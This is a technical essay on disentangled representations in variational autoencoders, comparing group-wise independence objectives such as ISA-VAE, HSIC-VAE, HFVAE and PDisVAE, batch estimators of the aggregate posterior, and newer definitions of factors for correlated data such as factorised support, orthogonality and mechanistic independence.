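In *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Auto-Encoders* (2018), Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues treat independent subspaces as one option among many. They propose a broader goal, "decomposition", with two conditions. First, the encoder's distributions for different images must overlap to a suitable degree. With too little overlap the code becomes a lookup table, and with too much it carries no information about the images. Second, the aggregate posterior must match a prior with the desired structure, which can be full independence, independent subspaces, clusters, sparsity or a hierarchy.

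Mathieu and colleagues also object to one dimension per factor because real data probably have far more factors than a model has latent dimensions. A one-to-one match is then impossible, even if all the factors are independent. Grouping does not fix this shortage, because it adds no dimensions.

They call the choice of structure "inherently subjective" because it depends on the intended use, and they say the same of full independence. On this view, groups can be worth using even if they are no more realistic than single dimensions. Li and colleagues instead make a claim about the data, so their claim can be true or false.

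### One group that holds everything

Group-wise independence has a loophole, since every code satisfies it if all latent dimensions form one group. The objective of Li and colleagues then reduces to that of an ordinary VAE. The symmetry-based definition has a similar loophole, because one can leave the symmetry group undivided. Higgins and colleagues assume that a useful division is already known.

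Theis closes the loophole for ISA by requiring irreducible groups. A random vector S is reducible if some invertible matrix A turns it into two shorter vectors that are independent of each other:

AS = (Y, Z), with Y independent of Z

If no such matrix exists, S is irreducible. An independent subspace analysis of data X is then an invertible matrix W such that

WX = (S₁, …, Sₖ)

where the groups Sᵢ are mutually independent and each is irreducible. Putting everything into one group now counts as a solution only if no matrix can split the data, which is a substantive fact about them. *Independent subspace analysis is unique, given irreducibility* identifies this requirement as the key condition for recovering the groups.

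A group can be dependent and still reducible. Turning the evenly filled square by 45 degrees into a diamond makes x and y dependent, since a point near the left or right corner must have y close to 0. But x + y and x − y are independent, so the pair is reducible. Li and colleagues likewise say that such a pair belongs in two groups. The simplified butterfly, by contrast, is irreducible. Because it is evenly filled and connected, it would have to be a parallelogram for two linear combinations of x and y to be independent.

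Even strongly correlated variables can be reducible. Suppose height and weight are jointly Gaussian, each with variance 1, and have a correlation of 0.9. Then weight − 0.9 × height is independent of height, so the pair is reducible. The same method splits any group of jointly Gaussian variables into independent single dimensions.

The restriction to matrices is essential because no group of continuous dimensions would be irreducible if all invertible maps were allowed. In the butterfly, the ratio y/|x| is spread evenly between −1 and 1 whatever the value of x, so x and this ratio are independent and together determine the location. Li and colleagues describe an inseparable pair in which the second variable is Gaussian, with a mean and variance that depend on the first. Subtracting that mean and dividing by the standard deviation makes the pair independent. Any pair of continuous variables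 can be made independent by replacing the second value with its percentile among points with the same first value.

For heart recordings, the restriction to linear maps has a physical basis, because electrical signals from the two hearts add approximately linearly at the skin. A VAE with a neural network decoder has no such restriction, so it can store x and y/|x| in two independent dimensions and reconstruct y by multiplying y/|x| by |x|. Li and colleagues nevertheless use only linear maps to judge whether a learned group is separable, so a group they call inseparable may still split under a nonlinear map.

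### Whether both claims call for groups

Full disentanglement requires independence and one dimension per factor. These requirements conflict when factors are dependent, whereas a factor with several dimensions violates only the second. The examples below compare human meanings with groups that are irreducible under linear maps.

| Data | Irreducible groups | Match with human meanings |
|---|---|---|
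| Location in the simplified butterfly | x and y together | One group for location |
| Colour with independent red, green and blue | Red; green; blue | One meaning split into three |
| Hue spread evenly around a circle | Both coordinates of the circle together | One group for hue |
| Height and weight, jointly Gaussian | For example, height; weight adjusted for height | No dimension for weight itself |

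Needing several dimensions to represent a factor is a reason for group-wise independence only when those dimensions are dependent. If the amounts of red, green and blue are independent, a fully independent code with three dimensions represents colour perfectly. The irreducibility condition would even rule out putting these dimensions in one group. People group them because they all concern colour, but this connection does not appear in the distribution. The case for groups is stronger for hue, because the two coordinates of a point on a circle constrain each other and no matrix can make them independent.

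Dependent factors raise the opposite problem, since a person can see them as distinct even when they share a group. In the collection of squares that must fit inside a frame, size depends on both coordinates of the position. If one group contains all three, a code with a separate dimension for size and a code that mixes size and position in every dimension satisfy the objective equally. Someone who wants to resize a square without moving it needs the first code. Irreducibility does separate the pair of height and weight, but into parts that do not correspond to the original properties.

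Small dependences can also merge the groups. If background warmth depends on gender, and gender depends on hair length, all three may belong in one group, and each further link can enlarge that group until it contains almost everything. Theis encountered a related problem, because estimation errors would make an exact search always return a single group. Theis's algorithm therefore allows a small deviation from independence between groups, and the number of groups it finds can depend on the size of the deviation allowed.

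## How models are trained to make groups independent

For each model in this section, the researcher divides the latent dimensions into groups before training. The models then push the groups towards independence in one of two ways. ISA-VAE replaces the Gaussian prior with one in which the groups are independent but the dimensions within a group can be dependent. HSIC-VAE, HFVAE and PDisVAE add a penalty on dependence between groups.

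### A prior with groups

Stühmer and colleagues built ISA-VAE around a prior whose density depends on the code z only through one number, f(z), which acts as a distance from the centre. If z₁ forms a group of its own and z₂ and z₃ form another, that number is

f(z) = ( |z₁|^p₀ + (|z₂|^p₁ + |z₃|^p₁)^(p₀/p₁) )^(1/p₀)

The inner bracket measures the length of the second group with the exponent p₁, and the outer one combines the two groups with the exponent p₀. Mathematicians call such a function L^p-nested, because it places one L^p norm (a generalised length) inside another. For any number of groups, write ‖g‖ for the length of group g, measured with that group's own exponent. Stühmer and colleagues choose the distribution of f(z) so that the prior becomes

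p(z) ∝ exp( −f(z)^p₀ / s ) = exp( −‖g₁‖^p₀ / s ) × … × exp( −‖gₘ‖^p₀ / s )

where s sets the overall width. The second step works because f(z)^p₀ is a sum over groups, and the exponential of a sum is a product. The groups are therefore independent under this prior.

The outer exponent p₀ controls how fast the density falls as a group's length grows. The inner exponent controls the shape of the lines of equal density within a group, which are diamonds at 1, circles at 2 and nearly squares at high values. If the inner exponent equals p₀, the powers cancel and ‖g‖^p₀ becomes a plain sum over dimensions, so the dimensions within the group are independent too. Otherwise they depend on each other. Setting all exponents to 2 gives the Gaussian.

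In an ordinary VAE, rotating the code does not change its density under the Gaussian prior. The change of exponents also removes this freedom. With p₀ = 2.1 and an inner exponent of 2.2, rotating the point (2, 0) by 45 degrees lowers f(z)^p₀ from 4.29 to 4.01, so the prior assigns a higher density to the rotated point. Within a group, the only rotations and reflections that leave this prior unchanged are those that reorder the dimensions or flip their signs. A group with an inner exponent of exactly 2 can still be rotated freely, whatever the value of p₀.

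The orientation that best fits the prior depends on the exponent as well as the data. Positions in dSprites fill a square. An inner exponent above 2 gives the prior a rounded square shape, which fits these positions best when each dimension records one coordinate, while an exponent below 2 gives it a rounded diamond shape, which fits best when the dimensions record the two diagonals. Stühmer and colleagues chose 2.2 for dSprites because they wanted the first orientation, and 1.9 for a set of synthetic faces because it gave better results there. The exponent would be harder to choose without known factors to check the results against.

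The inner exponents for the faces were also learned during training, starting from 2.0 with p₀ fixed at 2.1. The most frequent values for the three groups, in order of size, were 1.95, 1.98 and 2.17. The largest exponent was always above 2.1, so the prior never became fully independent.

However, exponents this close together allow very little dependence within a group. The dSprites models had five groups of four dimensions. With exponents of 2.1 and 2.2, the total correlation within such a group is less than 0.001 nats, compared with 0.31 nats for x and y in the simplified butterfly. A code with a strongly dependent group fits this prior almost as badly as it fits a Gaussian. At these settings, the prior mainly fixes the orientation of the code. Exponents further apart would allow more dependence.

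Training changes little, except that the KL term no longer has a closed form. The model instead estimates it as log q(z|x) − log p(z), using a code z sampled from the encoder. The encoder remains Gaussian, and gradients pass through the sampling step as before.

Groups in the code can be dependent even when the prior makes them independent. If the encoder is exact, the data are unlimited and the model fits them, the aggregate posterior equals the prior, so its groups are independent too, but real encoders are not exact. Lopez, Regier and colleagues (2018), in *Information Constraints on Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, argue that the usual encoder, which treats the dimensions as independent for each image, can introduce dependence that the prior does not have. In a linear Gaussian test where the exact answer is known, the codes of an ordinary VAE were more dependent than the exact ones.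 They therefore add a penalty on the aggregate posterior itself.

### Why independent pairs are not enough

The simplest penalty would compare each dimension in one group with each dimension in the other and add up the dependences. The counterexample from Li and colleagues, which appeared earlier in the form of three coins, shows why this fails. Let z₃ be the exclusive-or of z₁ and z₂, so that it is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Four outcomes are equally likely, and the other four never occur:

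| z₁ | z₂ | z₃ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |

Suppose z₁ and z₂ form one group and z₃ the other. The columns for z₁ and z₃ contain each of the combinations 00, 01, 10 and 11 once, so these two dimensions are independent. The same holds for z₂ and z₃, so a penalty on dependence between pairs of dimensions is zero. But the first group has 2 bits of entropy, z₃ has 1 bit, and all three dimensions together have only 2 bits. The between-group total correlation is therefore 2 + 1 − 2 = 1 bit, the largest value possible when one group is a single binary variable.

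For a user, this dependence defeats the purpose of separate groups. Changing z₃ while holding the first group fixed always produces one of the four outcomes that never occur, so the decoder was never trained on the resulting code.

Some researchers have nevertheless chosen pairwise independence as their goal. *Learning Disentangled Representation with Pairwise Independence* reports chi-squared tests on the attributes of CelebA. Some pairs passed as independent, but only one set of three did and no set of four. This suggests that independence among many single attributes is rare in photographs of faces, though in a dataset this large the test can reject independence even when the dependence is very weak. Pairwise independence is still not enough to separate groups, except in special cases such as jointly Gaussian codes, where two groups are independent whenever all correlations between them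 are zero.

### A kernel penalty

HSIC-VAE compares whole groups. It subtracts λ · HSIC(g₁, g₂) from the ELBO, where HSIC is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion and λ is a weight. The criterion uses two similarity functions, called kernels: k for codes in the first group and l for codes in the second. Roughly, it measures whether images with similar values in one group also tend to have similar values in the other. For three independent draws (u, v), (u′, v′) and (u″, v″) of the two groups,

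HSIC = E[k(u, u′) l(v, v′)] + E[k(u, u′)] E[l(v, v′)] − 2 E[k(u, u′) l(v, v″)]

With a suitable kernel, such as a Gaussian function of the distance between two codes, HSIC is zero exactly when the groups are independent.

In the exclusive-or case, suppose each kernel is 1 if its two arguments are equal and 0 otherwise. Two draws agree on the first group with probability 1/4, and whenever they do, they also agree on z₃, so the first term is 1/4. The second is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. The third is 2 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/4. HSIC is therefore 1/8, and the penalty detects the dependence. For the single dimensions z₁ and z₃, the same calculation gives 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/2 = 0.

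Lopez and colleagues estimate HSIC by replacing the expectations with averages over a batch of codes. The bias of this estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/n for a batch of n codes. With the kernels just used, a batch of 128 gives an average estimate of about 0.003 when groups of the same kind are independent, compared with 0.125 for the exclusive-or. dHSIC extends HSIC to more than two variables, so it can be used in models with more than two groups. The same penalty can also make a group independent of a recorded property, such as the direction of the light in a photograph.

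The drawback of HSIC is that its size depends on the kernels, so λ has no simple relation to the rest of the objective, which is measured in nats. If a Gaussian kernel is so narrow that any two different codes count as completely dissimilar, HSIC is close to zero even for dependent groups.

### Weighting the dependence between and within groups

HFVAE and PDisVAE use the between-group total correlation, which is in nats like the KL term of the VAE. Esmaeili, Bozkurt and colleagues (2018), in *Structured Disentangled Representations*, introduced the hierarchically factorised VAE (HFVAE), which extends the three-part split of the KL term by one step. For an independent prior,

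log [ q(z) / p(z) ] = log [ q(z) / ∏ q(g) ] + Σ log [ q(g) / ∏ q(zⱼ) ] + Σ log [ q(zⱼ) / p(zⱼ) ]

The first sum runs over groups, with its product over the dimensions in each group, and the second sum runs over single dimensions. The added terms cancel, as they did in the three-part split. Averaging over codes and adding the mutual information gives

average KL term = I(x; z) + B + W + Σ KL( q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ) )

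where B is the between-group total correlation and W is the sum of the total correlations within the groups. HFVAE assigns weights to the first three parts and maximises

E[log p(x|z)] − α I(x; z) − β B − γ W − Σ KL( q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ) )

PDisVAE, the partially disentangled VAE of Li and colleagues, has a simpler objective:

ELBO − β B

The ELBO already contains B once, along with the other three parts. The total weight on B is therefore 1 + β, and every other part keeps a weight of 1. With an independent prior, PDisVAE is thus a special case of HFVAE, as the weights show:

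| Model | I(x; z) | Between groups, B | Within groups, W | Each dimension against its prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| β-VAE | β | β | β | β |
| β-TCVAE | 1 | β | β | 1 |
| HFVAE | α | β | γ | 1 |
| PDisVAE | 1 | 1 + β | 1 | 1 |

In β-TCVAE, β is the full weight on the total correlation, whereas in PDisVAE it is the weight added to the default of 1. A PDisVAE with β = 5 therefore corresponds to a β-TCVAE with β = 6.

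PDisVAE reduces to an ordinary VAE when all dimensions are in one group, whatever the value of β. With one dimension per group, it becomes β-TCVAE with a weight of 1 + β. HFVAE also becomes β-TCVAE with one dimension per group, but with a weight of β. When all dimensions are in one group, HFVAE becomes an ordinary VAE only if α and γ are both 1. If α is 1 and γ is higher, it becomes β-TCVAE, because γ still penalises dependence among all the dimensions.

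The table also shows that PDisVAE still penalizes dependence within a group. Suppose two dimensions of a code copy x and y from the simplified butterfly. If they share a group, their dependence adds 0.31 nats per image to the loss, as in an ordinary VAE. If they are in different groups and β is 5, it adds 1.84 nats. The model can avoid even the smaller penalty by storing x and y/|x| instead, which are independent. PDisVAE therefore puts less pressure on dimensions within a group to be independent than β-TCVAE does, but no less than an ordinary VAE.

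HFVAE can be stricter still. For one experiment on newsgroup posts, Esmaeili and colleagues set β = 7 and γ = 4, which penalises correlations within a group four times as heavily as an ordinary VAE does. They described the model as "allowing correlations within a group", but it allows them only in the sense that it penalises correlations between groups more. Another experiment on the same posts used β = 0.1 and γ = 4, penalising correlations within groups more than those between groups, to find related topics in different groups.

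Setting γ to 0 would remove the penalty on W. The codes within a group could then follow any joint distribution with suitable one-dimensional marginals, but an independent prior would no longer describe them. Images generated from the prior would be worse, because the sampled codes would include combinations that the encoder never produces.

A prior with dependence inside the groups avoids this conflict. If the prior is a product over groups, as in ISA-VAE, the KL term compares each group as a whole with its part of the prior, so a dependent group adds no KL penalty if its distribution matches that part. PDisVAE's extra penalty on B does not involve the prior, so it would work unchanged with a prior of this kind.

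HFVAE treats dependent priors differently. For each level of grouping, it subtracts the total correlation of the code and adds the average of log [ p(z) / ∏ p(zⱼ) ], which is high where the prior gives more probability than the product of its marginals. Esmaeili and colleagues state that maximising the result matches the dependence in the code to that in the prior. This is correct when all weights are 1, because the terms then add up to a KL divergence from the prior, but it can fail with a higher weight.

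If the prior is the two coins that agree in 90% of tosses, a code in which both always show heads has zero total correlation. The added average is log₂ 1.8, or 0.85 bits, because two heads are 1.8 times as likely under this prior as they would be for independent coins. The code loses 2 bits because neither of its coins is fair. When the weight on dependence is above about 2.4, the gain exceeds the loss, and these terms favour the constant code over one that matches the prior. Reconstruction would heavily penalise such an extreme code, but the same pull towards the most likely combinations exists at any weight above 1.

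### Estimating the aggregate posterior from a batch

Computing the penalty B requires log q(z) for each code in a batch and log q(g) for each group. Computing these exactly would require encoding all N images in the dataset again at every training step, because the encoder keeps changing. Tschannen and colleagues note that this in principle rules out training on small batches, but that batch estimates often work well in practice.

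A plain average over the batch is a poor estimate of q(z) because one image matters more than the rest. Let x* be the image from which the encoder produced the code z. The density q(z|x*) is usually high, while q(z|x) is close to zero for most other images x. If a fresh batch leaves out x*, the average is usually too low. If a batch of M images includes x*, the average gives it a weight of 1/M instead of its true weight of 1/N, where N is the number of images in the dataset.

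The methods in use give the source image its own treatment. Chen and colleagues proposed weighted sampling, which divides the sum over the batch by NM:

q̂(z) = (1/NM) [ q(z|x*) + Σ q(z|xₘ) ]

Here the sum runs over the M − 1 other images in the batch. They also derived stratified sampling, which gives x* its true weight of 1/N, gives all but one of the other images a weight of 1/(M − 1), and gives the last one slightly less so that the weights add up to 1. The formula that Li and colleagues call importance sampling treats the other images equally:

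q̂(z) = (1/N) q(z|x*) + (N − 1)/(N(M − 1)) Σ q(z|xₘ)

Esmaeili and colleagues had already published the same formula for HFVAE. It follows from splitting the exact average into the source image's term and the terms for the other N − 1 images, then estimating the latter from the other M − 1 images in the batch.

For a dataset of 2,000 images and a batch of 128, the weights are:

| Estimator | Source image | Other images | Sum |
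|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted | 0.0000039 | 0.0000039 each | 0.0005 |
| Stratified | 0.0005 | 0.007874 for 126 images, 0.007374 for one | 1 |
| Importance sampling | 0.0005 | 0.007870 each | 1 |

In importance sampling, each of the 127 other images represents about 15.7 images of the dataset, so its weight is 15.7 times that of the source image. Weighted sampling gives all 128 images the same weight. It also underestimates q(z), by a factor of 128 if only the source image contributes and by a factor of about 2,015 if only the others do, so log q(z) is too low by 4.9 to 7.6 nats. The part of this error that is the same for all codes doesn't affect the gradients, but the excess weight on the source image does.

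Stratified and importance sampling both give unbiased estimates of q(z). Li and colleagues compare their variance, but their figures are for the variance of the weights, while the variance of the estimate is what matters for training. By their measure, importance sampling has an advantage of just under 0.5% in this example, and weighted sampling would be perfect because all its weights are equal. If the other images are a random sample without repeats, the variances of the two unbiased estimates differ by only about 0.003%. A clearer advantage of importance sampling is that it becomes exact when the batch is the whole dataset.

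The penalty uses log q(z), and no estimator in the table is unbiased for it. An underestimate of q(z) lowers the logarithm more than an overestimate of the same size raises it, so by Jensen's inequality the average of log q̂(z) is below log q(z) even when q̂(z) is correct on average.

For example, suppose the source image and 19 others each give a code a density of 100, and the remaining 1,980 images give it zero. The true q(z) is 20 × 100/2,000 = 1, and its logarithm is 0. In about 29% of batches, none of the 19 is present, and importance sampling gives an estimate of 0.05, with a logarithm of −3. The estimate rises to 0.84 if one of them is present and 1.62 if two are. The logarithm averages about −0.7, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Weighted sampling gives a lower average, about −7.2, but a standard deviation of only 0.5, because it puts more weight on the source image.

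Weighted sampling therefore has far more bias in this example but much less variance, and much of the bias is constant. This may help explain why Chen and colleagues found that weighted and stratified sampling performed similarly in preliminary experiments. They had chosen large batches to limit the bias, but found that β-TCVAE still worked with smaller ones.

B is the average of log q(z) minus the sum of the averages of log q(g). The estimates of all these averages tend to be too low, so their errors partly cancel, and the estimate of B can be too high or too low. Lopez and colleagues criticise β-TCVAE for using a lower bound on the total correlation, but Jensen's inequality gives a lower bound only for log q(z), not for the total correlation. The error in log q(z) is often the largest, because images that overlap in one group may be far apart in another, so fewer images in a batch contribute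 to the joint density.

FactorVAE's discriminator could estimate B without computing these densities if the shuffling step moved whole groups across the batch instead of single dimensions. It would also detect the exclusive-or, because half of the shuffled codes would be combinations that never occur among the unshuffled codes.

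## The case for separating factors that are not independent

On a third view, each factor should have its own latent dimension, even though real factors often depend on each other. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with foot length and body height. Tall people usually have long feet, so the two factors are dependent in almost any collection of photographs, but people can still imagine either one changing while the other stays the same. Because the factors are dependent, a code with independent dimensions cannot store height in one dimension and foot length in another. Group-wise independence allows this, because both dimensions can belong to the same group, but does not require it.

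### Three reasons to separate dependent factors

One reason to separate correlated factors is that a model may have to work on data where the correlations differ from those in training. Suppose all the training photographs show adults of the same sex and similar age. Foot length and height may then be so closely correlated that the model represents both with a single number for overall size. This number describes people with different proportions poorly, whereas separate dimensions for foot length and height can represent any proportions.

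Users may also want to change one factor alone. A code with independent dimensions can store height in one dimension and foot length adjusted for height in another. Raising the height dimension then also lengthens the feet, so users cannot change height alone by adjusting a single dimension.

The third reason is fairness. If a dimension mixes a protected attribute, such as sex, with a legitimate one, removing the first also removes part of the second. Separate dimensions solve only part of this problem. Suppose that, of the two coins that agree in 90% of tosses, coin 1 is the protected attribute and coin 2 is a qualification. If a code copies both coins, deleting the dimension for coin 1 leaves coin 2, which still predicts coin 1 with 90% accuracy. The independent code stores coin 1 and whether the coins agree. Deleting coin 1 from this code removes all information about it, but what remains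 carries no information about the qualification either. Separation therefore helps when a decision should ignore the attribute itself, but not when it should also ignore everything correlated with the attribute.

The usual training objective discourages separating dependent factors. Träuble and colleagues prove that if the factors are dependent and the model's prior is independent, the model can match the data distribution only with a code that mixes the factors. In the coin example, a model that copies each latent dimension to one coin generates disagreeing pairs half the time instead of a tenth. Its average log-likelihood is below the optimum by 0.53 bits per toss, which equals the total correlation. The code that records whether the coins agree reaches the optimum. The paper's experiments with 4,260 models are consistent with this result.

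A prior that can learn dependence removes this conflict, but it can fit the copying code and the code with the record equally well, so training no longer favors either one. Separating dependent factors therefore requires a definition of a factor that does not rely on independence, and researchers have proposed three.

### Every combination must be possible

Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, require only that every value of one factor can occur with every value of the others. Cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand, but a cow on sand is possible. In symbols, if S is the support of the codes, meaning the set of codes that can occur, and Sⱼ is the set of values that dimension j can take, then

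S = S₁ × S₂ × … × Sₖ

Independent dimensions always satisfy this condition, but dependent ones can satisfy it too. The two coins satisfy it because all four outcomes occur, while the squares that must fit inside a frame do not, because a large square never occurs near the edge.

To turn the condition into a penalty, Roth and colleagues use the Hausdorff distance, which measures how far one set extends beyond another. They estimate it from a batch of images:

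1. Encode the images and take the means as codes, without sampling.
2. For each pair of latent dimensions, combine every value of one with every value of the other.
3. Find the distance from each combination to the nearest pair of values that a real image produced, and keep the largest distance.
4. Add up these distances over all pairs of dimensions, and multiply the sum by a weight γ.

Suppose three images have the codes (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The combinations (0, 2) and (2, 0) lie farthest from any real code, at a distance of √2 from (1, 1), so the penalty before weighting is about 1.41. Adding two images with these codes would lower the penalty to 1. Adding a hundred images at (1, 1) would not change it, because the penalty does not depend on how often a code occurs. A model could reduce the penalty to zero by giving every image the same code, but the reconstruction term prevents this.

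Checking pairs instead of complete codes keeps the computation manageable. It also works better with finite data, which can cover every combination of two factors much more easily than every combination of ten. However, like pairwise independence, it can miss constraints that involve three or more dimensions at once. In the exclusive-or example, every pair of dimensions takes all four combinations of values, so the penalty is zero even though half of the eight complete codes never occur.

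Roth and colleagues tested the penalty, which they call HFS, in more than 20,000 models. They introduced correlations by drawing images with a probability proportional to exp(−(c₁ − c₂)² / 2σ²), where c₁ and c₂ are two factors scaled to run from 0 to 1. A smaller σ means a stronger correlation. They then scored the models' DCI disentanglement from 0 to 100 on images without correlations. The table gives the median scores on Shapes3D and dSprites. A "shared cause" is one factor that correlates with all the others.

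| Training data | β-VAE | HFS alone | β-VAE + HFS | β-TCVAE | β-TCVAE + HFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D, no correlation | 70.7 | 78.3 | 91.2 | 77.1 | 85.7 |
| Shapes3D, one pair, σ = 0.1 | 71.6 | 77.8 | 80.9 | 71.1 | 75.2 |
| Shapes3D, three pairs, σ = 0.1 | 37.1 | 47.5 | 47.9 | 47.3 | 51.6 |
| Shapes3D, shared cause, σ = 0.2 | 38.0 | 46.2 | 63.5 | 49.9 | 61.5 |
| dSprites, no correlation | 32.2 | 34.9 | 49.9 | 30.9 | 53.1 |
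| dSprites, one pair, σ = 0.1 | 9.5 | 13.6 | 19.7 | 24.0 | 26.5 |

The penalty raised the score in every row, but it did not remove the effect of correlation. With three correlated pairs, the best score on Shapes3D was still only 51.6. The penalty also helped when the factors were independent, so dropping a false assumption of independence cannot explain all of the gains. On MPI3D, a robot-arm image dataset, HFS with no KL term gave the best results.

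The codes were also more useful when the correlations changed, in line with the first reason for separating factors. Roth and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the true factors of Shapes3D from the codes. Adding HFS to β-VAE made little difference when the training and test data had similar correlations, but improved the predictions by up to 28% when the correlations differed greatly. HFS also reduced the need for labels. When the factors were uncorrelated, the relative gain in accuracy grew from 4% to 45% as the number of labelled images shrank.

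Factorised support alone does not determine the factors. The code that stores coin 1 and whether the two coins agree also takes all four combinations of values, so it receives the same penalty as the code that copies both coins. Roth and colleagues rely on the inductive biases of autoencoders to find the right code among those with factorised support.

### Factors that act in orthogonal directions

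Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, keep the condition on combinations and add one on the decoder. Let f be the function that turns factors into data, and let ∂f/∂zᵢ list how much each pixel changes when factor i changes slightly. Two factors act orthogonally if

∂f/∂zᵢ · ∂f/∂zⱼ = 0

where the dot means multiplying the two lists pixel by pixel and adding up the results.

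When a white bar on a black background moves to the right, pixels at its right end brighten and pixels at its left end darken. When it lengthens on both sides, pixels at both ends brighten. Multiplying the two changes pixel by pixel gives positive products at the right end and negative products at the left, which cancel when summed, so the effects of centre position and length on the image are orthogonal. The effects of left-end position and length are not orthogonal, because moving the bar to the right and extending it to the right both brighten pixels at the right end.

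Some familiar factors fail this test. A stronger lamp brightens a whole room, and lighter paint brightens one wall. The products are positive on that wall and zero elsewhere, so their sum is positive. Stühmer and colleagues described this kind of overlap, in which training replaces the true factors with orthogonal ones. Simon and colleagues treat orthogonality as part of the definition of a factor, instead of as a fact to check in each dataset. Under that definition, lamp strength and paint are not two separate factors, though most people would say they are.

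Several codes can also satisfy orthogonality. Simon and colleagues give the example of a ball on a field, whose position can be stored as x and y or as its distance r from the centre and its angle θ. Both codes are orthogonal, because moving outwards is always at right angles to moving around the centre. If the ball is equally likely to be anywhere on a rectangular field, x and y are independent, so independence would favour them. Full support favours them too, even if the ball spends most of its time in two opposite corners, because every x can occur with every y, but the largest distances occur only at the angles of the corners. On a round field, full support favours r and θ, because every distance can occur at every angle, but a large x cannot occur with a large y. The favoured code therefore depends on the shape of the region, not on which coordinates people find natural.

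The theorem rests on two main assumptions:

1. The factors act orthogonally at every point. In addition, compare the directions of any two candidate codes for the same data. If the rotation between them stays constant, to every order, when any single factor changes, it must also stay constant when several factors change together.
2. The possible factor values form a bounded region without holes, which becomes a cube after stretching each factor separately. This is full support for a bounded region.

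If f is also invertible and smooth enough to equal its Taylor series around each point, the data determine the factors up to their order and individual scales. The proof compares two codes that satisfy the assumptions. After stretching, both fill a cube, and the map from one code to the other takes faces to faces. On each face, one direction of the first code must match one direction of the second. Along an edge, where several faces meet, all the directions match. At a corner, the rotation between the codes is therefore constant when any one factor changes alone. The additional condition extends this to cases where several factors change together, and the smoothness of f extends it from the corner to the whole cube.

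The result restricts the decoder, so it does not contradict Locatello and colleagues' theorem that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible in general. But it relies heavily on the additional condition on joint changes. For example, if the data fill a square, one can draw a grid on it whose lines curve slightly in the interior but always cross at right angles and follow the four sides at the boundary. This grid is orthogonal, and every combination of its coordinates occurs, yet each coordinate mixes x and y. Only the condition on joint changes excludes it. Simon and colleagues argue that an effect that appears only when several factors change together would belong to none of them. The result therefore excludes effects that belong to a group of factors as a whole.

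### Tests of orthogonality

Simon and colleagues trained 720 models on synthetic data with three, six or nine factors. The models were normalizing flows, which are invertible networks that can compute the probability of each observation exactly. The factors were independent in half of the experiments and dependent in the other half, but every combination could always occur. Half of the models had a penalty for non-orthogonal directions:

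Σ log ‖∂f/∂zᵢ‖ − log |det J|

J is the matrix whose columns are the lists ∂f/∂zᵢ, and |det J| is the volume they span. For the columns (1, 0) and (1, 1), the product of the lengths is 1.41 but the area is 1, so the penalty is about 0.35. When the columns are at right angles, the area equals the product of the lengths and the penalty is zero.

All the models fitted the data about equally well, but those without the penalty consistently failed to recover the factors. With the penalty, recovery was often close to perfect, and about as good for dependent factors as for independent ones. Recovery was less reliable with nine factors, where training more often settled on a distorted code. To prevent such distortions, Simon and colleagues also used a loss that keeps points near the boundary inside the expected region. This loss requires some knowledge of that region. Computing the full matrix J at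 every step is too slow for images.

An experiment on images tested the idea in reverse, by removing orthogonality from a model that already has it. The encoder of an ordinary VAE outputs a Gaussian with a separate σ for each dimension, which pushes the decoder towards orthogonal directions. β-FlowVAE replaces this Gaussian with a normalizing flow, so the dimensions can depend on each other even for a single image. The objective still includes the KL term with its independent prior. The table shows averages over ten runs.

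| Dataset and score | β-VAE | β-TCVAE | β-FlowVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, DCI disentanglement | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| dSprites, MIG | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Shapes3D, DCI disentanglement | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.18 |
| Shapes3D, MIG | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.06 |

β-FlowVAE's scores were lower than β-VAE's by about half or more, even though its more flexible encoder can match the independent prior better. If independence were enough, β-FlowVAE should have scored higher. The drop is good evidence that β-VAE's success does not come from independence alone, although a flow changes more about the encoder than its orthogonality. The experiment does not show that orthogonality can separate dependent factors in images, because the factors in both datasets are independent.

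### Factors that change different parts of the data

Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, also define factors by how they act on the data, but their factors can have several dimensions. Their simplest criterion, Type D, requires two factors to change disjoint parts of the data. If g produces the data, and a and b are any dimensions of two different factors, then for every pixel n

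(∂gₙ/∂a) × (∂gₙ/∂b) = 0

Orthogonality requires only that these products sum to zero, whereas Type D requires every product to be zero. The centre and length of the white bar fail Type D because both affect the pixels at both ends. The positions of the bar's left and right ends satisfy Type D.

As in independent subspace analysis, a factor must also be irreducible, which here means that no change of coordinates within the factor splits it into parts that affect disjoint sets of pixels. Suppose the true factors satisfy both conditions, and a model reproduces the data with the same number of groups of latent dimensions that also affect disjoint sets of pixels. Matthes and colleagues prove that each group then corresponds to exactly one true factor, at least locally. The dimensions within a group can still be mixed in any invertible way. If the model has fewer groups than there are factors,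 some groups contain several whole factors.

The result therefore concerns groups, much like the results on independent subspaces, but the grouping follows the mechanism that produces the data. A scene with two balls, one in each half of the image, shows how much this can matter:

| Properties | Grouping by statistics | Grouping by Type D |
|---|---|---|
| Position and colour of one ball, independent of each other | Separate groups | One group |
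| Heights of the two balls, usually similar | One group | Separate groups |

Position and colour share a group under Type D because both change the pixels at the edge of the ball. The heights of the two balls affect different pixels, so they stay separate no matter how strongly they are correlated. Changing the correlations in the dataset would change the statistical grouping but not the Type D grouping.

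The criterion suits scenes made of distinct objects, but shadows, reflections, transparency and partial occlusion violate it because they let two objects affect the same pixel. Matthes and colleagues therefore propose weaker versions. One allows two sets of affected pixels to overlap as long as neither contains the other. Another requires the true factors to give the sparsest description of how the data change. In synthetic tests with two, three or five groups, they trained autoencoders with a penalty on shared effects. This method worked when the true groups overlapped slightly, but training was more likely to end in a poor solution when they overlapped more.

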